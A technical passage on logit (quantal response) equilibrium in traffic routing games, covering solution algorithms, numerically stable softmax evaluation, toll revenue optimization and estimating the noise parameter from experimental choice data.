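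A steep logit response slows the simplest algorithms. Suppose an algorithm moves the flows a fixed fraction s of the way to the logit response at each step. Bagchi and Boyles prove that, near equilibrium, the error shrinks by a factor of about 1 − s per step if s is small enough. Some errors, such as a wrong division of route flows that leaves the link flows correct, do not change any costs and so shrink by exactly this factor. Other errors change costs strongly, and the algorithm overshoots when correcting them unless s is at most of order ε. With s = 0.03, reducing the error by a factor of ten million takes about 530 steps. Because s must shrink with ε, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

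Newton's method uses the derivative of the response to choose each step, so it needs fewer of them. The step δ solves

(I − DF)δ = F(x) − x,

where DF is the derivative of F with respect to the shares. The matrix is εI + SC divided by ε, so a program that can take Newton steps can also compute the effects of tolls. *DiLLSUE* compares four methods on the Sioux Falls network with ε at a tenth of the average trip cost on empty roads. Successive averages did not reach the required accuracy in 10,000 iterations. Anderson mixing, which extrapolates from the last few iterations, took about 900 iterations and 9 seconds. Newton's method took about 200 steps, but each was expensive, and the total was 33 seconds. Its advantage appeared at lower noise, where the extrapolation methods deteriorated.

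In the same tests, the average difference between logit and Wardrop link flows on Sioux Falls fell from 28.6% to 0.33% as ε fell from the average trip cost to a hundredth of it. On the Eastern Massachusetts network, the difference was still 11.2% at the lower ε. A noise level that is small relative to trip costs therefore does not guarantee a small bias in the flows. On the Anaheim network, Newton's method stalled before reaching the required accuracy at every noise level tested.

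When a program has to estimate costs from samples, low noise also makes errors in those estimates cause larger errors in the choice probabilities. Under a bound that Akbaş and colleagues prove for a learning algorithm, reducing ε tenfold requires a hundred times as many samples to keep the probabilities equally accurate.

### Reducing the noise gradually

Newton's method works near the equilibrium but can fail further away. In the two-route game at ε = 0.01, the response is almost flat at an even split. If the method starts there, it behaves like exact best response, and the share on A jumps to 0, then to 1, then back to 0.

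The usual remedy is to solve the problem at a large ε first and use the solution as the starting point for a smaller ε. But the method can still fail if ε is reduced too much at once. At ε = 0.1 the equilibrium share is 0.353. Starting from this value at ε = 0.01, Newton's method moves to 0.148, then to 1, and then again jumps between 0 and 1.

The derivative with respect to ε gives a better starting point. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.176, so lowering ε by 0.09 should lower the share to about 0.338. From there, two Newton steps reach the correct value of 0.3356. As another safeguard, *DiLLSUE* accepts a Newton step only if it reduces the mismatch between the flows and the response to them.

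In a nonatomic game where each link's cost depends only on its own flow and never falls as that flow rises, the matrix εI + SC is always invertible, so the equilibria form a single smooth path with no turning points. This procedure can therefore fail only if its steps are too large or its arithmetic is too inaccurate.

Atomic games are harder because the path of equilibria from uniform play can turn back toward larger ε. If a program only lowers ε, the equilibrium it is following disappears at the turning point, and the program either fails or jumps to a distant equilibrium. Path-following methods avoid this by treating ε as another unknown and measuring progress by distance along the path. The matrix I − DF is singular at a turning point, but the path still has a well-defined direction, so the program can follow it while ε rises and later falls.

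The game theory software package Gambit follows the principal branch in this way. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial on the package, calls this the right method. He warns against fixed-point iteration at separately chosen noise levels because it can oscillate and, when there are several equilibria, may find one on a different branch. He says the practical limit for fitting these equilibria to data is about 100 strategies in total.

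A crossing of several paths is a more serious problem, because the direction is no longer unique. In the game with two drivers and two roads, three paths meet at ε = 1/2. Above that value, a toll on A that only driver 1 pays changes his probability of taking A at the rate

−ε/(4ε² − 1).

The rate is −0.33 at ε = 1, −1.4 at 0.6 and −12.6 at 0.51, and its magnitude grows without bound as ε falls toward 1/2. So the toll's effect can be unbounded in an atomic game, even though both roads get slower with use. Below ε = 1/2, a program that treats the drivers identically stays at the even split, but a small rounding error may send it to one of the other paths. A small toll on one driver separates the paths, but if the toll is very small, they still pass so close together that a long step can jump from one to another.

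### Evaluating the exponentials

The logit formula can fail on a computer even when the choice probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. With routes of 10 and 10.01 minutes and ε = 0.01, the correct probabilities are 73% and 27%. But standard double-precision arithmetic rounds both exp(−1000) and exp(−1001) to zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. If the exponents are large and positive, as they can be with payoffs or subsidies, the exponentials become too large to represent.

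To avoid this, subtract the lowest cost m from every cost before taking exponentials:

P(i) = exp(−(cᵢ − m)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(−(cⱼ − m)/ε).

The common factor cancels, so the probabilities are unchanged. The largest term is now 1, and the sum lies between 1 and n. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) reports that all the major deep-learning frameworks use this form. Some terms may still round to zero, but *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) explains that this is harmless because they are negligible next to the 1 in the sum.

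The soft minimum needs the same correction:

M = m − ε ln Σⱼ exp(−(cⱼ − m)/ε).

When drivers choose link by link, a program should store the soft minimum at each node instead of the node's weight, which may be too small to represent. It should also calculate ln P(i) as (M − cᵢ)/ε, because if P(i) rounds to zero, its computed logarithm is minus infinity.

### Choosing tolls for revenue

Suppose the operator of route A in the two-route game wants to maximize revenue, which is the toll t multiplied by the share on A. Without noise, revenue is t(1 − t)/3, and the best toll is 0.5, which earns 0.083. At ε = 0.01 the best toll is 0.51 and earns 0.086, and at ε = 0.1 it is 0.64 and earns 0.110. If the operator charges 0.64 but drivers minimize their costs exactly, revenue is about 0.077, or 8% below what a toll of 0.5 would earn.

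If tolls have an upper limit and every link cost rises with flow at some minimum rate, the highest revenue with noise converges to the highest revenue without it as ε goes to zero. A fixed toll adds only a linear term to Beckmann's potential, so the earlier √ε bound on link-flow errors holds with the same constant for every toll. Revenue therefore converges uniformly across the allowed tolls.

Without congestion, this argument fails because a small change in a toll can move all the drivers at once. Gilbert, Marcotte and Savard (2015) study this case in *A Numerical Study of the Logit Network Pricing Problem*, where route costs depend on tolls but not on traffic. They prove in an appendix that the highest logit revenue still converges to the highest deterministic revenue as the noise goes to zero, provided that tied drivers in the deterministic problem choose the route that earns the operator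 the most.

The proof bounds the highest logit revenue from below and then from above as ε goes to zero. For the lower bound, reducing all of the best deterministic tolls by the same small percentage makes the highest-toll routes strictly cheapest among those that were tied, and loses almost no revenue. Logit drivers concentrate on these routes as ε shrinks, so the highest logit revenue can't fall much below the highest deterministic revenue. For the upper bound, the best logit tolls for a sequence of noise levels going to zero, together with the resulting flows, have a convergent subsequence. Only the cheapest routes carry traffic in the limit, so the limit is a possible outcome of the deterministic problem and can't earn more than its best outcome.

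The theorem concerns the best tolls, which are difficult to find. Gilbert and colleagues describe the logit problem as highly nonconvex, with many local optima. They find nearly optimal tolls by solving an approximate problem and then improving the result step by step. *Mixed-logit network pricing* (2014), by the same researchers, lets sensitivity to price vary among drivers and reports that the extra smoothing helps to locate nearly optimal tolls.

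Reducing the noise gradually does not always lead to the best deterministic toll. The 2015 study's appendix uses a network with two groups of drivers to prove that, at a fixed noise level, logit revenue can exceed deterministic revenue by any amount. The same network shows how an algorithm can go wrong. Suppose 30 drivers can avoid a toll road at a cost of 0.3 each, and one driver can avoid it at a cost of 10. The toll road costs nothing beyond the toll. If drivers minimize cost exactly, a toll of 0.3 attracts everyone and earns 9.3, while a toll of 10 attracts only the last driver and earns 10.

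At ε = 1, however, the best toll is about 1.5 and earns 11.9, because many of the 30 drivers pay it by mistake. By ε = 0.5, a toll of about 8.6 earns more than any low toll. But an algorithm that starts with the best toll at ε = 1 and adjusts it in small steps as ε falls keeps the toll low. It ends with a toll of 0.3 that earns 9.3, although 10 is possible.

The convergence theorem also gives no rate. One of the approximations replaces a curved entropy term with linear pieces, and its error bound has the smallest possible route probability in the denominator. That probability can shrink exponentially as ε falls, so keeping the bound small may require exponentially many pieces.

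A planner with only a few prices to set can search over a grid. Torrico and colleagues did this for Bogotá, computing the unique smoothed equilibrium for each combination of prices. They found that charging different prices in different areas can raise more revenue than a uniform price and give every socioeconomic group higher welfare.

To reduce total travel time, each road's toll can equal its flow times the slope of its cost, which is the delay an extra driver causes others. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* proves that, on parallel roads, adjusting tolls slowly towards this rule brings tolls and traffic close to the point that minimizes total cost minus ε times entropy. In the two-route game, this point is the even split at every ε, with tolls of 0.5 on A and 1 on B. In general, this point differs from the true optimum when ε is positive. The theorem holds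 at a fixed noise level, and its error bound does not specify how the constants grow as ε falls.

### A routing experiment with a convergence guarantee

Akbaş and colleagues give conditions under which repeatedly applying a smoothed response converges, and they test their method on a routing game. Many users repeatedly connect to a server by either a stable route that costs 0.50 or a cheap one that costs 0.20. A good connection is worth 1. Everyone's chance of a good connection next time falls as more users have a bad one.

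The proof shows that each iteration brings any two population states closer together. This requires that a user's next state depend only weakly on his current state, his route and the population, and that the noise ε exceed a threshold, which is 0.793 in this game. The experiment uses ε = 2, for which the theorem guarantees that each iteration shrinks the distance to equilibrium to at most 71% of its previous value. The program reached the equilibrium, to numerical accuracy, in 20 iterations. At equilibrium, about 23.8% of users have a bad connection.

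A noise level of 2 is large compared with a price difference of 0.30, so users choose almost at random. About the same share take the stable route whether their connection is good (47%) or bad (48%). As ε goes to zero, the guaranteed factor grows without bound and the proof no longer applies. Below the threshold, the theorem does not establish whether the equilibrium is still unique or the iteration still converges.

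In this game, both are true at every noise level. Congestion reduces the chance of a good connection by the same amount on both routes and imposes the same penalty on both, so it never affects which route a user prefers. With the published parameters, each iteration shrinks the distance to equilibrium to 22% of its previous value when ε = 2, and to 25% when users choose exactly. In the exact case, users always take the cheap route, and 29.3% of them have a bad connection at equilibrium. The experiment therefore confirms the guarantee above the threshold, but it can't show whether noise is necessary for convergence. Testing that would require a game in which congestion changes which route users prefer.

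## Estimating the noise from observed choices

Observed choices determine ε only relative to the cost differences the players faced, so an estimate from one game need not hold in another with higher stakes. In the laboratory fits below, ε is positive except in one block of four rounds, where one standard method gives zero and another gives infinity. A good fit is weak evidence for a model of noisy choice unless the analyst restricts the random errors in advance.

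### Maximum likelihood

The maximum-likelihood estimate of ε is the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Suppose that N drivers choose among routes with fixed costs, and nᵢ of them take route i. With θ = 1/ε, the logarithm of the probability of their choices is

Σ nᵢ ln P(i) = −θ Σ nᵢcᵢ − N ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to θ is −c̄, where c̄ is the mean cost under the logit rule. The likelihood is therefore highest when c̄ equals the drivers' observed average cost. If 60 of 100 drivers take the 10-minute route, 30 take the 11-minute route and 10 take the 14-minute route, their trips average 10.7 minutes. The logit rule gives the same average at ε = 2.15 minutes, which is the estimate of the noise. Its standard error is approximately ε²/√(N·Var(c)), or 0.41 minutes.

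Bland and Turocy compare two ways of estimating ε in a game, where the costs depend on the choices. The equilibrium method computes the logit equilibria for all values of ε and picks the equilibrium that makes the data most probable. The payoff method, which Bajari and Hortaçsu introduced in 2005 for auction data, calculates each option's expected payoff from the observed frequencies and treats these payoffs as fixed when estimating ε. It is much faster in large games because it never solves for an equilibrium. The two methods agree if the observed frequencies are exactly a logit equilibrium.

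Otherwise, the two methods can disagree completely. Suppose that 30% of drivers take route A in the two-route game from the introduction. Every logit equilibrium puts between a third and a half of the traffic on A, so the equilibrium method fits the nearest share, a third, and estimates ε as zero. But when 30% take A, it costs 1.3 and B costs 1.4, so most drivers are on the more costly route. Logit choice with any positive precision would put most of them on A at these costs, so the payoff method estimates ε as infinite.

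### Units and stakes

The choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of travel times to ε, so the estimate of 2.15 becomes 129 if we measure the three routes' travel times in seconds instead of minutes. For the same reason, we can't tell from one set of trips how drivers would choose if the trips took twice as long. The fastest route's share would rise from 56% to 70% if ε stayed at 2.15 minutes, but it would remain at 56% if ε also doubled.

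The evidence on these two assumptions is mixed. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices did not become less variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. They conclude that errors can grow with the stakes, as they do under the power rule. Haile and colleagues cite a case in which a single error distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs, a study of auctions that rejected a fixed distribution, and another study in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games.

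Differences between people can make the estimated noise grow with the stakes. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias*, examines the use of a single logit rule for a population of people who differ. Suppose that half of the drivers have ε = 0.1 and the other half have ε = 10. If two routes differ in cost by 1, then 23.8% of all drivers take the higher-cost one, and a single logit rule fits this share with ε = 0.86. If the gap is 2, the share is 22.5% and the fitted ε nearly doubles to 1.62, although no driver's ε has changed.

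With field data, the analyst must also decide which features of a route drivers care about. If routes differ in both travel time and toll, the analyst can use drivers' choices to estimate ε in both minutes and money, and the money figure divided by the time figure is the value of time. For example, if ε is 4 minutes, or equivalently 1 euro, drivers value an hour at 15 euros. Leurent's ε of 4.3 minutes for Paris was assumed, not estimated from observed choices.

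### Estimates from laboratory games

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to several earlier experiments by maximum likelihood. To make the estimates comparable, they converted the payoffs to US cents at 1982 prices. One experiment, by Jack Ochs, used a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player wins 1.11 cents after Up and Left, and 0.28 cents after Down and Right. The second player wins 1.11 cents after either of the other two combinations.

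In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses Up half the time and the second chooses Left 20% of the time. With noise, the larger prize attracts the first player to Up more than half the time. Bland and Turocy replicated McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates with the equilibrium method and added estimates from the payoff method. Converted to ε in cents, the results are:

| Rounds | Up | Left | ε, equilibrium method | ε, payoff method |
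|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | 0 | infinite |

In the last four rounds, Up and Left had the higher expected payoffs, but both players chose them less than half the time. The estimate of zero arises in the same way as in the two-route example. No logit equilibrium has Up below 50%, so the equilibrium method stops at the Nash equilibrium, the end of the path. Bland and Turocy point out that the payoff method can estimate infinite noise even when play is arbitrarily close to this Nash equilibrium. The payoffs there are nearly equal, so a small shift in the frequencies can change which option is better.

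Under the equilibrium method, the estimated ε rises before it falls, so precision does not increase steadily with experience. A single ε for both players is misleading, because fitting each player separately to the observed payoffs gives different values. Over the first three blocks, the first player's ε falls from 2.1 to 0.9 to 0.3, while the second player's goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.3. The two players have nearly the same ε only in rounds 33–48.

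Turocy also gives McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for two games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Barry O'Neill's game, which has four options per player, the precision is about 1.3, so ε is about 0.8 cents. In Rapoport and Boebel's game, which has five, the precision is about 0.25, so ε is about 4 cents. The estimated noise therefore differs by a factor of about five, although the stakes are similar: the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs is 9.1 cents in O'Neill's game and 11.4 cents in Rapoport and Boebel's.

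Small samples make such comparisons unreliable. Turocy simulated 100 data sets from Ochs's game, each with 50 plays and a true precision of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50, but only half of them fell between 1.05 and 1.88, and they ranged from 0 to 5.2. The payoff method's estimates averaged 1.35.

### A route-choice experiment

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) tested Nash predictions on a congestion game and did not fit a logit model. In each of 12 sessions, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n users, the main road took 6 + 2n units of time and the side road 12 + 3n. The participants did not know these formulas. In half the sessions, they learned only the travel time on the road they had taken, and in the other half they learned both times.

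In every pure Nash equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and each trip takes 30 units. The average number on the side road was 5.98 when people saw only their own travel time and 6.06 when they saw the travel times on both roads. But the number on the side road kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 in every session. On average, 4.8 people changed roads each round when they saw only their own travel time, and 4.3 when they saw both.

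The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player takes the side road with probability 27/85, or 31.8%. It predicts an average of 5.72 players on the side road and 72% more road changes than occurred. Selten and colleagues reject both predictions.

A logit equilibrium matches the average but not the switching. If everyone takes the side road with probability q, its expected time exceeds the main road's by 85q − 27, so the equilibrium condition is

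85q − 27 = ε ln((1 − q)/q).

An average of six people on the side road means q = 1/3, which gives ε = 1.9. But if everyone chose independently each round, about 8 people should change roads between rounds, almost twice as many as actually did. The average alone can't show that ε is positive, since having six people on the side road is also a pure Nash equilibrium.

The Gibbs distribution, which describes drivers who revise their routes one at a time, by contrast predicts fluctuations that are too small. At ε = 1.9, the standard deviation of the number of people on the side road would be only about 0.6. Matching the observed fluctuations would require an ε of about 45, more than the travel time, and the side road would then carry about eight people on average. Neither model matches both the average and the behaviour over time with a single ε.

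Selten and colleagues classified 44% of participants as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip, and 14% as contrary responders, who tended to change after a fast one. A contrary responder may expect a fast road to be crowded next time. A model that makes each driver more likely to choose whichever road was faster last time would not describe this group.

A simulated learning process without a noise parameter came closer to the data. Each simulated player chose among always taking the main road, always taking the side road, responding directly and responding contrarily. Players chose each strategy with probability proportional to its accumulated payoffs plus a starting value. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting values, and one combination kept six summary statistics, including average road use and switching, within the range of the experimental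 sessions. They chose the starting values to match these statistics, so the agreement is not an independent test.

### Fitting any behaviour

A close fit may be weak evidence for quantal response equilibrium, because the model can match any behaviour if the random errors are unrestricted. Haile and colleagues prove that it can still match any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 if the errors are independent across options but have different distributions, or if they have the same distribution for every option but are correlated.

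To see how correlated errors can do this, suppose that two routes cost 1 and 2, and we want 90% of drivers to take the costlier one. Each driver imagines a saving on each route. The saving on the cheaper route is uniformly distributed from 0 to 20. The saving on the costlier route is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20, so it has the same distribution. In 90% of cases, the costlier route's imagined saving is larger by 2, which outweighs its extra cost of 1. Replacing 20 with another number gives a different percentage.

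More observations of the same game do not help, since the errors can be chosen to match any observed frequencies. Any test of quantal response equilibrium therefore depends on additional assumptions about the errors, though the result isn't evidence against the model. The regularity conditions of Goeree and colleagues, which require better options to have higher probabilities, rule out the example above.

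### What the restrictions forbid

In Ochs's game, regularity alone excludes 85% of the possible pairs of choice probabilities. The first player must choose Up at least half the time if the probability of Left is above 20%, and the second must choose Left at most half the time if the probability of Up is above 50%. Both inequalities reverse when the probabilities are below those thresholds. Together, these conditions require the probability of Up to be at least 50% and that of Left to be between 20% and 50%. The observed frequencies lie within these limits in the first three blocks but not in the last.

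Goeree and colleagues analyse a similar game in which a sixth of all outcomes are consistent with regularity. They also prove that the first player chooses Up more often when the prize for Up rises, whereas in the Nash equilibrium this probability stays at one half. Ochs and others observed the increase in experiments.

For two roads and identical drivers, regularity requires the share on each road to lie between the symmetric Nash share and one half. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, the average number on the side road must therefore be between 5.72 and 9. All 12 session averages are in this range, from 5.85 to 6.17. This is weak evidence for logit in particular, because every other regular rule makes the same prediction.

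Logit with one common ε is more restrictive. For routes of 10, 11 and 14 minutes, the odds of the first over the third must equal the fourth power of the odds of the first over the second, because the time gaps are 4 minutes and 1 minute. In the sample of 60, 30 and 10 drivers, the odds of the first over the second are 2, so the odds of the first over the third should be 2⁴ = 16, but they are 6. With 100 drivers, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 drivers in the same proportions, a standard goodness-of-fit test would reject the logit rule.

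In games with two players and two options each, the equilibria usually lie on one or more curves if both players share the same ε. Giving each player a separate ε removes this restriction. Goeree and colleagues show that in their game, logit with separate noise levels can reach every point inside the region that regularity allows. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model with a common ε failed and the experimenters proposed separate values.

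Regularity can also fail for a plausible reason, such as drivers being unfamiliar with the worst route. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options and independent normal errors, which we can restate as routes that cost 1, 2 and 3. Suppose drivers judge the first two accurately, with an error variance of 0.01, but misjudge the third, with a variance of 10. The worst route then gets about 26% of the choices, while the middle one gets almost none. Goeree and colleagues say they know of no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

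Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare games. One of their tests assumes only that the error distribution stays the same when costs change, and does not require logit or regularity. Suppose that roadworks end and the expected times on three routes change by −3, −1 and +2 minutes, after allowing for the new traffic. Under this assumption, neither the share of drivers on the first route nor the combined share on the first two can fall. A fall in either share too large to be chance would reject every model with additive errors whose distribution is unchanged.

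### Whether the noise goes to zero

Compte (2023) notes that one original reason for studying quantal response equilibrium was that people may need experience to learn a best response. If experience removed the noise completely, estimates of ε would fall towards zero over many rounds with the same stakes. Ochs's data do not show this decline, because the only estimate of zero comes from the four rounds in which both players favoured the worse option.

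Selten and colleagues found some sign of learning. When participants saw both travel times, the number of road changes declined over the rounds in all six sessions. When they saw only their own, it declined in two sessions, rose in two and had no clear trend in the others. The number of people on each road kept fluctuating in all 12 sessions. Players in a mixed Nash equilibrium also choose at random, so these fluctuations do not prove that ε is positive. A positive ε fits the average, but the experiment gives no estimate of how ε changed over the 200 rounds.

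Even perfectly consistent choices would leave some uncertainty about ε. Suppose that two routes differ in cost by 1 and all 50 independent choices are for the cheaper one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ε is then zero. But at ε = 0.36, the logit rule still gives a 5% probability of 50 such choices, so the data do not rule out smaller positive values at the 5% significance level. More choices of this kind would lower the upper limit on ε, but no finite number could bring it to zero.
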